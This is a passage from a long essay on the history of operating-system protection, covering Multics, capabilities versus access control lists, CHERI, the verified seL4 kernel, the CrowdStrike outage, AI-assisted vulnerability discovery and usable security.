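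In *On the Security of UNIX*, a note distributed with the 1979 edition, Ritchie wrote that Unix "was not developed with security, in any realistic sense, in mind". Its first users were colleagues in a research laboratory, who had much less to fear from one another than the customers of a commercial time-sharing service did.

### Why Unix displaced Multics

Bell Laboratories left the Multics project in April 1969 because the system was late and nobody could say when it would be ready. Many histories of Unix begin with the failure of Multics, and Ritchie wrote in 1984 of "the failure of Multics to deliver promptly any sort of usable system". In a web article on myths about Multics, Van Vleck, Gintell and colleagues, several of them former Multics developers, object that these histories confuse Bell's departure with the end of the project. MIT opened Multics to paying users in October 1969 and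 ran it for almost 20 years. Honeywell sold it from 1973 and earned several hundred million dollars from it. At its peak, Multics had about 77 sites worldwide. Development stopped in 1987, and the last site closed in October 2000.

The developers also judged that Multics had met six of the nine goals its designers set in 1965 and partly met the other three. Continuous operation was one of those three, because Multics was never as reliable as electricity or the telephone. The developers were grading their own work, but the dates alone are enough to show that Multics did not die in 1969, as the story has it. They accept that it sold to fewer customers than they had hoped and that people now use other systems.

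Complexity is a good explanation for why Bell left but a poor one for what happened in the 1980s. The developers agree that the original design was too complicated, but say they had largely simplified it by the mid-1970s. Unix's descendants have since grown far larger than Multics without losing their users.

Hardware prices and the difficulty of moving Multics to other machines probably mattered more. A Multics installation cost millions of dollars, while Thompson and Ritchie reported in 1974 that Unix could run on equipment costing as little as $40,000. They had also rewritten Unix in C, and by 1978 programmers had moved it to computers from another manufacturer. Multics depended on segments and rings, and only Honeywell made a processor that could run it. The protection hardware therefore hurt Multics commercially by tying every customer to one expensive supplier.

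Honeywell could have built cheaper and faster machines with the same features. Van Vleck and colleagues blame company politics, citing an account by Dick Hill, and say that Multics had no champion among the senior executives. There was still demand, as some customers kept using Multics for more than a decade after its cancellation because they could not easily find its features elsewhere. But with so few sites, the executives also had a commercial reason not to pay for a new processor. Management may well have decided when Multics ended, but Unix would have been hard to compete with anyway because it was cheaper and portable.

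### The features that came back

By 2002, Karger and Schell thought computer security had got worse since their study. Companies were connecting systems weaker than Multics to the internet, although the two men had considered even a strengthened Multics unsafe in such an open setting. They partly blamed the makers of small computers, who had assumed a machine with one user needed little protection. Manufacturers said customers would not pay for strong security, while customers said nobody had offered it.

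Manufacturers have since brought back several Multics features, often in a different form. Segments largely disappeared, for example, so processor designers attached the execute permission to pages, small fixed-size blocks of memory. Windows access control lists brought back the exception that troubled Saltzer by letting an owner deny access to a named user, such as Smith. Windows, macOS and Linux still lack the small verified kernel that Karger and Schell considered essential.

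The years below mark when each feature reached a widely used product. Choosing them takes some judgement, because less common systems often had the feature earlier. Digital's VMS, for instance, had access control lists in the 1980s.

| Multics feature | Year it became common elsewhere | How it returned |
|---|---|---|
| Access control lists on files | 1993 | Windows NT had them from its first version, and Windows XP brought them to home computers in 2001. |
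| Strings and arrays with enforced lengths | 1996 | Java enforced them in applications. Most operating system kernels stayed in C, though Linux accepted its first Rust code in 2022. |
| Data that the processor will not execute | 2004 | Windows XP Service Pack 2 used a new no-execute bit on each page, at first mainly for Windows' own programs. |
| Mandatory access control in the standard product | 2005 | Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 turned SELinux on by default. Android enforced it throughout the system from 2014. |
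| More than two privilege levels in regular use | 2005 | Intel processors gained an extra level for hypervisors. Most operating systems still use only two levels themselves. |
| A hardware fault when a program runs past the end of an object | Not yet common | Apple's iPhone 17 (2025) uses memory tags that catch many of these errors. |

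## Capabilities and access control lists since 1966

Multics and Unix both store permissions with the file. The alternative is to store permissions with each program as capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that name an object and prove the holder's right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder compared a capability to a ticket. In *Thinking About Capabilities*, Shapiro (2004) credits the term to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, who proposed the idea at MIT in 1966. Capabilities suit least privilege well because a program can receive exactly the ones its job needs. Most commercial products nevertheless adopted access control lists.

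### The access matrix

In 1971 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described permissions as a table, the access matrix, with a row for each user or program and a column for each object. Here three employees share three files:

| | Stock levels | Price list | Payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | read, write | read | none |
| Smith | none | read | none |
| O'Hara | read | read, write | read, write |

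If the system stores the table by column, each file has an access control list. The list for the stock levels lets Jones read and write the file but lets O'Hara only read it. If the system stores the table by row, each person has a set of capabilities. Jones has one for reading and writing the stock levels and another for reading the price list.

Access control lists and capabilities hold the same information, so many people concluded that the two schemes were equivalent. Miller, Yee and Shapiro objected in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) that a table of permissions shows them at one moment and leaves out the rules for changing them.

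Suppose O'Hara wants to let Smith read the file of stock levels. With an access control list, O'Hara needs permission to change the list so that he can add an entry for Smith. Every program Smith runs can then read the file. With capabilities, O'Hara's program sends a copy of its read capability to one of Smith's programs, and Smith's other programs don't get access. Jones, who can also read the file, could send Smith a copy of his capability without asking O'Hara, provided his program can communicate with Smith's. With a list, Jones couldn't change the permissions, but he could still read the file and send Smith the contents.

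If O'Hara changes his mind, he can delete Smith's entry from the access control list, and the system will refuse Smith the next time it checks. If he gave Smith a capability instead, he cannot remove it from Smith's program, so he can revoke it only if he arranged a way to do so when he granted it.

An access control list also makes it easy to find out who can read the payroll, apart from anyone who could add themselves to the list. In a capability system, finding out would require searching every program for a payroll capability. But if an intruder takes over one program, its capabilities show immediately what the intruder can reach, whereas with lists someone would have to check every file.

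### The confused deputy

Around 1977, a user of Tymshare, a commercial time-sharing service, destroyed the company's billing records with a compiler. Norm Hardy, who worked on the system, described the incident in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, changing inessential details.

The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. It collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in the same directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there. The billing file, BILL, was also in SYSX.

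1. A user ran the compiler, which let him name a file for debugging output. He named BILL.
2. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing.
3. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to files in SYSX. It could, so the system opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote the debugging output over the billing records.

The user had no right to write to BILL. The system checked the access, as complete mediation requires, and correctly found that the compiler had permission. But the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and the request contained only a file name, so the compiler could not indicate that it meant to use the user's authority. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. Access control lists do not solve the problem, because a list that lets the compiler write to a file also lets it do so at a user's request.

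The compiler could have refused to write debugging output in SYSX, but some users might have had good reason to put it there. It could have rejected the file name BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files, and programmers would have had to update the compiler whenever someone added another. Tymshare instead let programs choose which of their two authorities to use, much as a privileged Unix program can temporarily act as the user. Some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the rules for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

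In a capability system, the compiler would have a capability for the statistics file but no general right to write in SYSX. The user would have to supply a capability for the debugging file. The compiler would use the first capability to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. The user has no capability for BILL to supply, and typing the name would do nothing because the compiler would not open files by name. Miller and colleagues warn that a carelessly written program can still be tricked in the same way if it tries each of its capabilities until one works.

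Web developers know the problem as cross-site request forgery. A malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a payment request to his bank. The browser automatically attaches the cookie that identifies him, so the bank treats the request as his own. A common defence is for the bank to require a random secret that only its own pages contain. The secret works much like a capability sent with the request.

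### Early capability systems

When the 1975 paper appeared, two universities were building complete capability systems. Hydra, at Carnegie Mellon University, enforced capabilities in software and let a trusted procedure gain more rights over an object than its caller had. For example, a user could hold a capability for a mailbox that didn't let them read it directly, and pass that capability to a mail program that could read the mailbox. The CAP computer at Cambridge, built under Maurice Wilkes and Roger Needham, checked capabilities in the processor.

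In 1981 Intel introduced the iAPX 432, a processor that used capabilities to control access to every object in memory. In tests the following year, it ran at about a quarter of the speed of Intel's 80286 at the same clock rate, and it failed commercially. Robert Colwell and colleagues later attributed much of the slowness to causes other than capabilities, such as the lack of a data cache and a compiler that used slow protected calls even where ordinary ones would do. The 432 was therefore weak evidence that capabilities had to be slow, but it probably discouraged other manufacturers from using them.

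Hardy's experience with the compiler convinced him that capabilities were necessary, and he helped build KeyKOS, which ran on IBM mainframes in the 1980s. He had feared that capabilities would take up most of the storage, but he reported that they replaced so many other mechanisms that his company's capability systems were usually smaller than comparable ones based on lists. He worked for the firm that sold KeyKOS, so he was not a neutral judge. In the 1990s Jonathan Shapiro, who co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, built EROS on a similar design. EROS ran on ordinary PCs, and in tests published in 1999 its basic operations were about as fast as Linux's.

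### Revocation, confinement and auditing

By 2003 many researchers believed that capability systems had flaws no designer could remove, including that nobody could revoke access once a program had a capability. Miller and colleagues replied with a method that David Redell had described in 1974. To give Smith revocable access to the stock levels, O'Hara gives him a capability for a forwarder, a small program that passes Smith's requests on to the file, instead of a capability for the file itself. O'Hara keeps a separate capability that switches the forwarder off. Once O'Hara switches it off, Smith still has his capability but can no longer use it to reach the file. If Smith has passed it to a colleague, the colleague loses access too.

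This shows that revocation is possible, but it is less convenient than editing a list. O'Hara has to set up the forwarder before he grants access. With one switch, he can't later cut off the colleague while keeping Smith's access. The method also works only when requests travel as messages that a forwarder can pass on, not when a program reads memory directly.

The second objection concerned confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data while preventing the program from releasing it. In 1984 Earl Boebert described an attack on a system with two levels of secrecy. Programs at the high level could read low-level memory but not write to it, a rule meant to stop them from leaking secrets downwards. In the attack, a low-level program stored its capability for writing to low-level memory in that memory. A high-level program read the capability and could then use it to copy secrets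 into low-level memory.

The attack works only if programs can store capabilities anywhere they can store data. KeyKOS, EROS and most other capability systems treat the two separately, so a high-level program can be allowed to read low-level data but not low-level capabilities. Miller and colleagues also cite a formal proof that systems with this separation can enforce confinement. They quote Paul Karger, one of the two men who broke into Multics. He wrote in his 1988 thesis that capability systems had a "fundamental inability" to solve the problem, but eight pages later he described how KeyKOS solved it.

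Boebert's objection still applies where a capability is just a string of characters. Many online services let a user share a document through a long, unguessable link that works for anyone who has it. The service cannot stop someone from copying the link into an email. Separating capabilities from data does not stop a program from leaking information through side channels such as timing.

Capability systems are weakest on auditing, which *Capability Myths Demolished* does not discuss. A system that uses access control lists has to identify the user before it can check the list, so it can easily record that Smith read the payroll at 10.05. A capability system need only check that the request came with a valid capability, which Smith may have got from someone else. In 2007 Miller, Jed Donnelley and Alan Karp proposed Horton, a protocol that uses forwarders to record who is responsible for each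 request. Capability systems can therefore support auditing, but their designers have to add it.

The USENIX Security conference rejected the 2003 paper *Capability Myths Demolished*, as Miller (2003) reported in *Notice of New Thread*. Jerry Leichter later admired parts of it but complained that it cheated by answering each objection with an extension to the capability model. His criticism appears in a mailing-list reply of the same title by Frantz (2015). The complaint is only partly fair on revocation, because Redell's forwarders were already almost thirty years old in 2003.

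The two sides also disagreed about what counts as part of the protection system. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro argued that the supposed proofs against capabilities covered only who held access to what, and left out the programs in between, such as O'Hara's forwarder, which can limit access further. Counting those programs answers the claim that revocation is impossible, but the owner then depends on them being correct.

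### Why lists won and where capabilities survived

Access control lists suited the people who ran computers. An administrator knows the employees by name and can decide which of them should read the payroll, but cannot keep track of thousands of running programs. Lists also last as long as the files they protect. The capability systems KeyKOS and EROS regularly had to save the state of all running programs to disk, partly because the programs' capabilities would otherwise have been lost when the machine was switched off.

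Existing software was probably an even bigger obstacle. Programs written for Unix or Windows rely on being able to open, by name, any file their user may open. A pure capability system does not allow this, so someone must rewrite the programs or imitate the old system for them. Few customers would accept that for protection whose benefits they could not easily see.

Capabilities survived in Unix as file descriptors. Like a capability, a descriptor lets the program that holds it use a file without another permission check. A program can send a descriptor to another program that could not have opened the file itself. Miller and colleagues say descriptors are not quite equivalent to capabilities, because ordinary permissions control the channel through which programs send them. A descriptor still works after the file's permissions change, so Unix has the revocation problem too.

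Unix users pass these near-capabilities to programs without noticing. When a user types a command that sends a program's output to a file, the shell, which reads the user's commands, opens the file with the user's permissions and gives the program a descriptor. If Tymshare's compiler had received its debugging file this way, the system would have refused to open BILL.

Robert Watson and colleagues built on descriptors in Capsicum, which they presented in 2010 and later became part of FreeBSD, a version of Unix. A program opens what it needs and then enters capability mode, in which it can no longer open files by name and can use only the descriptors it already has or is later given. The researchers tried this with tcpdump, which interprets network traffic and so handles data from strangers. It opened its source of traffic before giving up its other access, so an attacker who took it over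 could do little. But tcpdump could then no longer look up the names of other computers, because the standard library opened files and network connections to do this. The researchers had to move the lookups to a separate service.

WebAssembly is a format for running compiled programs safely on different systems. Its system interface, begun in 2019, is based on the same idea. The host can give a program a descriptor for one directory, and the program can open files inside that directory but cannot use a path that leads out of it.

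Hardy had warned that systems which added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both. Capsicum avoided much of this problem by leaving ordinary programs unchanged and removing the older kind of access only from programs that entered capability mode.

Pure capability systems survived too, mainly in specialised devices. The best known is seL4, a small kernel whose developers proved in 2009 that its code matches its specification. The kernel records which capabilities were derived from which, so a program that holds an original can delete every copy made from it without having set up a forwarder.

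### CHERI

Capabilities can also protect individual pieces of a program's memory. In languages such as C, a program finds data through a pointer, which on most processors is just a memory address. If a mistake or an attacker changes the address, the program may read or overwrite the wrong part of memory. In 2010 the University of Cambridge and SRI International, an American research institute, started CHERI, a project to replace these pointers with capabilities that the processor checks.

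On a 64-bit processor, a CHERI pointer is 128 bits long and has one additional hidden bit. The draft specification from RISC-V International (2024), which maintains an open standard for processor instructions, describes three protections:

- **Bounds** are the lowest address the program may use through the pointer and the first address beyond the permitted range. If a 20-character name starts at address 1000, the bounds are 1000 and 1020, and the processor allows an address *A* only if 1000 ≤ *A* < 1020. A program that tries to copy 200 characters there stops at the twenty-first.
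- **Permissions** determine whether the program may read, write or execute what is inside the bounds.
- **The validity tag**, the hidden bit, shows that the capability is genuine. Software cannot switch it on directly. If a program writes ordinary data over any part of a capability in memory, the processor clears the tag, and any later attempt to use the pointer causes an error.

When a CHERI machine starts, the processor supplies capabilities that cover all of memory. Software makes every other capability from these, and can narrow the bounds or remove permissions but cannot widen the bounds or add permissions. This is stricter than Hydra, where a trusted procedure could gain rights. Early CHERI pointers took 256 bits because they stored both bounds in full. The current format compresses the bounds, so they are exact for small objects but may have to be rounded for large ones.

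CHERI's designers drew on least privilege and a newer rule, intentional use, which requires a program with several rights to choose explicitly which one to exercise. Neumann (2017), in *Fundamental Trustworthiness Principles*, added this rule to the 1975 principles at Watson's suggestion and described it as a defence against confused deputies. Neumann also acknowledged that the CHERI instruction set did not address covert channels, in which programs pass information through shared resources.

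Bounds alone don't stop a program from using an old pointer to memory it has freed, since the pointer is still valid. CHERI systems can search memory for such pointers and clear their tags before reusing the space. This revokes the pointers without a forwarder, but the search takes time. In 2020 Microsoft's security team estimated that CHERI, combined with other defences, would have stopped at least two-thirds of the memory safety flaws reported to the company the year before.

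The tags take up little space, one bit for every 128 bits of memory, or about 0.8 per cent. Doubling the size of pointers takes up more memory in programs that use many of them. The best evidence on speed comes from Morello, a prototype processor that Arm made for researchers in 2022. Watson and colleagues reported in 2023 that a standard set of programs ran about 15 per cent slower with every pointer protected. Much of the slowdown occurred because the prototype predicted jumps in the program poorly when they changed bounds. With code that avoided the problem, the slowdown was about 6 per cent. The researchers estimated that an improved processor could reduce it to 2 or 3 per cent, but nobody had built one to confirm this.

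### Chips and standards in 2026

The first commercial CHERI chips are for small embedded devices. In November 2025 the developers of CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for such devices, expected the British company SCI Semiconductor to begin mass-producing its ICENI chips in the new year (CHERIoT Platform, *CHERIoT 1.0*, 2025). By September 2026 SCI had made its first devices and raised £5 million to increase production (Tech.eu, *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips*, 2026). The company had orders worth just over £2 million and government contracts worth £7.7 million, so it still depended much more on public money than on sales.

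Other companies were preparing products. Cox (2026) reported in *Codasip Shifts Focus to Cyber-Resilient SoCs, Divests Low-End RISC-V Business* that Codasip, a processor design firm, had agreed to sell its low-end business to concentrate on CHERI. Oliver (2026) reported in *Wind River Joins the CHERI Alliance* that Wind River was adapting VxWorks, an operating system for safety-critical equipment, to CHERI on RISC-V with British government support. Makers of mainstream phones, laptops and servers had not adopted CHERI.

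The common CHERI standard for RISC-V processors missed the August 2025 approval date set in RISC-V International's *CHERI Ratification Plan*. In October 2025, reviewers were still discussing how to organise and name the extensions, according to the organisation's *RISC-V Tech Journal*. A May 2026 copy of the specification is labelled stable, a stage before it is frozen and approved, and includes a warning that anything could still change. That month, developers of LLVM (2026), a widely used set of compiler tools, added initial support based on a draft.

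CHERI's supporters are also trying to avoid the compatibility problem that held back earlier capability systems. OpenTitan (2026), an open-source project whose security chips are in Chromebooks, announced in July that its next chip would support CHERI as an option. Customers with certified software that relies on the chip's existing memory protection can leave CHERI off and run that software unchanged.

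## Economy of mechanism and the growth of trusted code

CHERI limits what a mistake in a program can do, while economy of mechanism aims to reduce the number of mistakes. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection code small enough for people to inspect line by line, because normal use does not expose its flaws. At 200 lines an hour, a common pace for careful inspection, a reviewer needs 50 hours to read 10,000 lines and more than a century of full-time work to read the source code of Linux 7.2, a version from 2026.

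### From kilobytes to millions of lines

Code that runs in the processor's privileged mode can bypass every check, so all of it belongs to the trusted computing base. Karger and Schell recalled in 2002 that the ring 0 supervisor of Multics took up about 628K bytes in 1973, which was then considered very large. UC Riverside's lecture slides *Multics* (2025) give one count of 54,000 lines, already too many to verify formally. Karger and Schell compared the supervisor with the SELinux module and its example policy, which totaled an estimated 1767K bytes, almost three times as much, without counting the Linux kernel itself. They called the numbers "quite inexact" and offered them only as a warning.

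Leemhuis reports in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* that Linux passed 20 million lines in mid-2015 and 40 million in early 2025, and that it grows by about 400,000 lines with each version. OSTechNix's *linux kernel 7 2 43 million lines of code* counts 43,179,595 lines in version 7.2. That is about 800 times the figure for Multics.

These totals are larger than the amount of code any one computer has to trust. The count for 7.2 includes comments, blank lines and documentation. More than half of the source is drivers, the programs that operate particular devices, and a computer loads only the drivers for hardware it has. The files for AMD's Radeon graphics chips alone run to around 5 million lines, according to ahanova.pages.dev's *linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines*.

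### How many flaws to expect

Multiplying a program's length in thousands of lines by the number of defects that remain per thousand lines gives a rough estimate of its total defects. Published estimates of that rate range from 0.5 for the best code to an average of 6 (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018, *The Jury Is In*). Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, uses 1 to 3 as a rule of thumb. The table applies a low and a fairly high rate to a small kernel and to Linux 7.2. Its middle row assumes that a particular machine runs one line in ten.

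| Code | Lines | Defects at 0.5 per thousand | Defects at 3 per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small kernel | 10,000 | 5 | 30 |
| One-tenth of Linux 7.2 | 4.3 million | 2,200 | 13,000 |
| All of Linux 7.2 | 43.2 million | 22,000 | 130,000 |

The calculation assumes that defects are equally common in both kernels, although a small kernel's code may be more difficult per line. It also treats all defects alike, when most are useless to an attacker. If one in a hundred lets an attacker past the protection, the middle row still gives between 22 and 130 such defects, while the small kernel probably has none. The exact numbers are unreliable, but the small kernel would need several hundred times as many defects per line to close the gap.

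### Moving services out of the kernel

Linux, Windows and macOS keep most of their services in the kernel, a design called monolithic. To read a file on Linux, a program calls the kernel, which contains the file system. In a microkernel design, the kernel does little more than divide up memory and processor time and pass messages. The program sends its request through the kernel to a file server, an ordinary program with access to little besides the disk. An attacker who takes over the file server can damage files but can't alter the kernel or the network software.

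A microkernel makes the processor do extra work. For each request, the processor has to enter and leave the kernel twice instead of once, and switch to the memory of the server handling the request and back. Microkernels were popular in the 1980s but slow, and IBM lost about $2 billion on one microkernel system. In 1993 Jochen Liedtke showed with his L4 kernel that messages between programs and servers could be much faster. A message and its reply on L4 typically take 500 to 800 processor cycles, well under a microsecond.

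In his keynote talk *Why change the kernel ...?*, Heiser (2025), who helped design the L4 descendant seL4, estimated the overhead for a busy machine. He assumed 61,000 requests a second, each needing two round trips of 1,000 cycles each, which comes to 122 million cycles a second, or about 4 per cent of one 3 GHz processor core. Heiser is a supporter of microkernels, and the overhead would be higher for software that makes many more small requests.

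### What the seL4 proof covers

A kernel of 10,000 lines is short enough for people to inspect and even to prove that it does what its designers specified. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel. The kernel then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, the language closest to the processor's own instructions.

The researchers first wrote a working prototype in the programming language Haskell and later translated it automatically into a detailed specification. They also wrote an abstract specification of what each call to the kernel does, but not how. They then proved that the detailed specification does only what the abstract one allows, and that the C code does only what the detailed one allows. A computer program checked every step of the proofs. So no request from a user's program, however malformed,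 can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or overflow one of its buffers.

Most of the effort went into conditions that must hold before and after every kernel operation. For example, every reference the kernel might use must lead to an object of the expected type. The researchers needed more than 150 of these conditions and had to show that no kernel operation breaks any of them.

The proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and most of the rest went into reusable tools. Writing the kernel had taken just over two person-years. Whether the proof was expensive depends on which estimate for conventional high-security certification it is compared with. Klein and colleagues put certification at $10,000 a line, or $87 million for seL4, whereas *Proof Statistics*, a web page from their own group, Trustworthy Systems, gives $1,000 a line,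 or $8.7 million.

Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before its proof began in earnest. The proof uncovered another 144 in roughly 7,500 lines, or 19 per thousand lines. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, and quite a few could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. This was a young research kernel, so its defect rate is naturally higher than that of a product with years of use. But the result supports Saltzer and Schroeder's low opinion of testing as a way to find protection flaws.

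The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. Researchers have since removed the need to trust the compiler by proving that the compiled machine code matches the C code. By 2026, according to Heiser, the kernel had grown to 10,000 to 12,000 lines and its proofs to well over a million. The proofs still covered only one processor core and did not rule out timing leaks. No proof can establish that the specification describes what people want, but the abstract specification is much shorter than the C code and easier to check.

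Changing a verified kernel can also take a lot of work. One simple call took a day to design and program and less than a week to prove. When the developers added single-use capabilities for replies, they changed less than 5 per cent of the code but needed about a person-year to repair the proof, because the new feature broke conditions that the rest of the kernel relied on.

Every new operation must preserve all the old conditions, and every old operation must preserve the new ones. The work therefore grows roughly with the square of the size. Linux 7.2 is about 5,000 times as long as seL4 was in 2009, so by this rule it would need 25 million times seL4's 11 person-years, or some 270 million person-years. Nobody has tested the rule near that scale, and dividing the code into independent modules would greatly reduce the work. Even so, it is easy to see why Heiser called verifying Linux "completely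 out of the question" in *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), a post on his blog microkerneldude.

### Counting the flaws a microkernel would have stopped

Biggs and colleagues tried to measure the benefit of a smaller kernel. They took all 115 Linux flaws listed as critical in a public database by late 2017 and asked what each would have done in an imaginary system with all of Linux's functions, built on seL4. They judged the effect on a single well-written application that needed networking, file storage and a display. Two of the researchers classified each flaw separately, and the third decided where they disagreed. They had too little information to classify three of the flaws.

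| Effect on the application | Flaws | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| None, with any microkernel | 33 | 29% |
| None, if the microkernel is verified | 12 | 11% |
| It could lose a service, such as the network | 19 | 17% |
| An attacker could read or alter some of its data | 43 | 38% |
| As serious as on Linux | 5 | 4% |

One flaw in the first group was in a wireless device driver. A malicious network packet could make the driver overwrite the kernel's memory on Linux, but only the driver's own memory on a microkernel. One of the five flaws that stayed critical was in a phone's touchscreen driver, which needed a connection through which it could also replace the phone's start-up software. An attacker could therefore take control before any kernel was running.

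The headline result, that 96 per cent of the flaws would no longer be critical, comes from comparing real software with a system that nobody has built. The imaginary system has none of the flaws that programmers would introduce while rewriting Linux's services, and its application is designed to distrust those services, unlike most existing applications. The sample is also unevenly spread over time, with 74 of the 115 flaws carrying identifiers from 2016 or 2017. Classifying the flaws takes judgement too, and the results are not always consistent. The researchers explain in the text why one file-system flaw threatens only the availability of a service, but their full table lists it as also threatening the secrecy and integrity of data. All three researchers worked at the institution that developed seL4.

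The method provides good evidence of where known flaws were and how much an attacker gained because that code ran in the kernel. Most of the flaws were in services that don't need the kernel's privileges, and no plausible reclassification would change that. The method can't show how many flaws a complete microkernel system would have. Commercial microkernel systems, including QNX and INTEGRITY, have also had critical vulnerabilities.

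### The CrowdStrike outage

A manufacturer that keeps its own kernel code under control may still let other companies add their code to the kernel. The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, which checks computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs as a kernel driver, so it can start early, monitor most activity and resist being switched off.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a routine update to the rules this driver uses to recognise attacks. The rules could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the twenty-first, so the driver had never tried to read it. One of the new rules checked it, which made the driver read past the end of the list. Because the driver was running in the kernel, Windows crashed, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

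CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many computers by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices had crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

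The mismatch between 20 and 21 went unnoticed through months of ordinary use, much as one would expect from the 1975 argument. But a simple check on the length of the list would have prevented the crash, and sending the update to a few thousand machines first would have limited the damage. The outage is therefore weak evidence against large programs as such, but much stronger evidence against interpreting frequently changed rules inside the kernel, because the same mistake in an ordinary program would have stopped Falcon and left Windows running.

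Apple had started moving security products out of the macOS kernel in 2019. Microsoft said after the outage that it could not simply do the same, because in 2009 it had promised the European Commission to give other companies' security products the same access to Windows as its own. In June 2025 Microsoft announced a private preview of a platform for running security products outside the kernel, with CrowdStrike among the participants. It also began requiring its security partners to release updates in stages, and added a way to repair machines remotely when they cannot start. In November 2025 it said it would raise its standards for signing drivers and provide more standard drivers, so that manufacturers need fewer of their own. None of these announcements banned security companies from the kernel.

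### Who pays for small code

The usual explanation for the growth of trusted code is that buyers pay for features and cannot see simplicity. This fits Linux well, because a company that adds a driver sells more of its hardware, while nobody earns anything by deleting one. A second-year student wrote a 569-line network driver for LionsOS, a simple system based on seL4. The Linux driver for the same network controller has 4,775 lines, partly because it has more features.

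Manufacturers build small trusted parts when someone who would bear the losses from a failure insists on them. Payment companies require that independent laboratories evaluate the chips in bank cards. iPhones keep their encryption keys in a separate processor, the Secure Enclave, which runs Apple's own version of L4. Cloud companies would lose customers if one customer could read another's data, and in December 2025 Amazon announced a small, formally verified component to keep virtual machines apart on its newest servers. The Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in production cars since 2024.

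The market explanation is therefore right about general-purpose systems but incomplete. Public agencies in the United States, Britain and Germany pay for much of the continuing work on seL4's proofs, so private demand alone has not funded it. Expertise is also scarce. seL4 comes without a file system, networking or drivers, and Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Most of the successful products built on it so far needed help from its creators or from several graduates of their university.

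These small parts also protect less than a small kernel would, because they leave the large operating system beside them unchanged. An attacker who takes over a phone's main system may be unable to copy the keys in the phone's secure processor but can still read the messages on the screen.

### When machines can read the code

AI systems have begun to do the line-by-line inspection that people cannot manage. In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan tested OpenAI's o3 model on part of the Linux kernel's file-sharing code that contained a flaw he already knew about. The model was less reliable when it had more code to search. It found the flaw in 8 of 100 attempts when given about 3,300 lines, but only once when given about 12,000. In the longer test, it also found a serious flaw that nobody had reported.

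Newer models are far better at finding vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 22 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser in early 2026. In April it fixed 271 more, found by an early version of Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview. Willy Tarreau, a Linux developer who helps handle security reports, wrote that the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week two years earlier and was now receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct.

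These results support the defect arithmetic, since mature and heavily tested programs contained many more flaws than people had found. They also weaken part of the 1975 argument. If a machine can read millions of lines for little money, code no longer has to be small for anyone to inspect it, and a well-funded project may be able to remove flaws faster than its programmers add them. But a search that finds no flaws doesn't prove that the code has none. Attackers can also run the same search, and they need only one flaw that defenders have missed or users have not yet patched.

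AI may also help with proofs, where small code still has an advantage. Most components of a typical LionsOS system have fewer than 500 lines, and early trials suggest that automated tools can verify them one at a time because seL4 keeps them from interfering with each other. Heiser expects LionsOS to be fully verified in 2027.

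## Psychological acceptability and usable security since the 1990s

Even a verified kernel enforces only the permissions that people give it, so if a manager mistakenly lets everyone read the payroll, the kernel will allow it. Psychological acceptability, the last of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, aims to prevent such mistakes. Under this principle, protection should be easy to apply and should match the user's own picture of what they are protecting.

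A design can satisfy one part and fail the other. Clicking a button to share a folder is easy, but the owner may not realise that it also shares every folder inside.

### A shared list in Multics

An early version of Multics failed on the second part. Each directory had a common list, which the supervisor treated as if it came at the end of the access control list of every file in the directory, so an owner could grant access to all the files with one entry.

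Saltzer's 1974 paper on Multics explained how one change to a directory's common access list could have different results for different files. Suppose an owner adds O'Hara to the common list so that he can read every file in the directory. Multics checked each file's own list before the common list and applied the first matching entry. If one file's own list already refuses everyone on O'Hara's project, he can read the other files but not that one.

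The designers replaced the common list with an initial list, which the system copied onto each new file in the directory. After that, a file's own list showed everyone who could access it. But changing the initial list did not affect existing files, so the owner had to change their lists as well.

Multics set the default permissions for new files by directory, which turned out to suit people's habits because they got the right default without having to remember to change it. Zurko and Simon, in *User-Centered Security*, contrasted this with Unix, where the default applied to a whole session and someone who moved from public to private work was unlikely to remember to change it.

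### From a principle to a research field

Mary Ellen Zurko and Richard Simon published that paper in 1996. They observed that least privilege and fail-safe defaults had become standard in the security literature, but hardly anyone had worked on making security easy to use. They found only two published studies since 1985 that applied usability methods to secure systems. In one, users kept making the same kinds of error even as they gained experience. In the other, a team met its usability target for a data-entry application by testing mock-ups with users and improving them.

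Zurko and Simon partly blamed the field's military origins for its neglect of usability. Armed forces select and train people to follow even tiresome procedures exactly, so the designers of early secure systems had little reason to make those systems pleasant to use. Office workers are less likely to follow such procedures.

In a study published in 1999, Anne Adams and Angela Sasse examined how office workers used passwords. They collected 139 questionnaires, about half of them from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a construction company. Half of the questionnaire respondents wrote their passwords down in some form, and half used linked passwords, such as a name followed by 1, then 2, then 3. Several blamed the rule that made them choose a new password every month.

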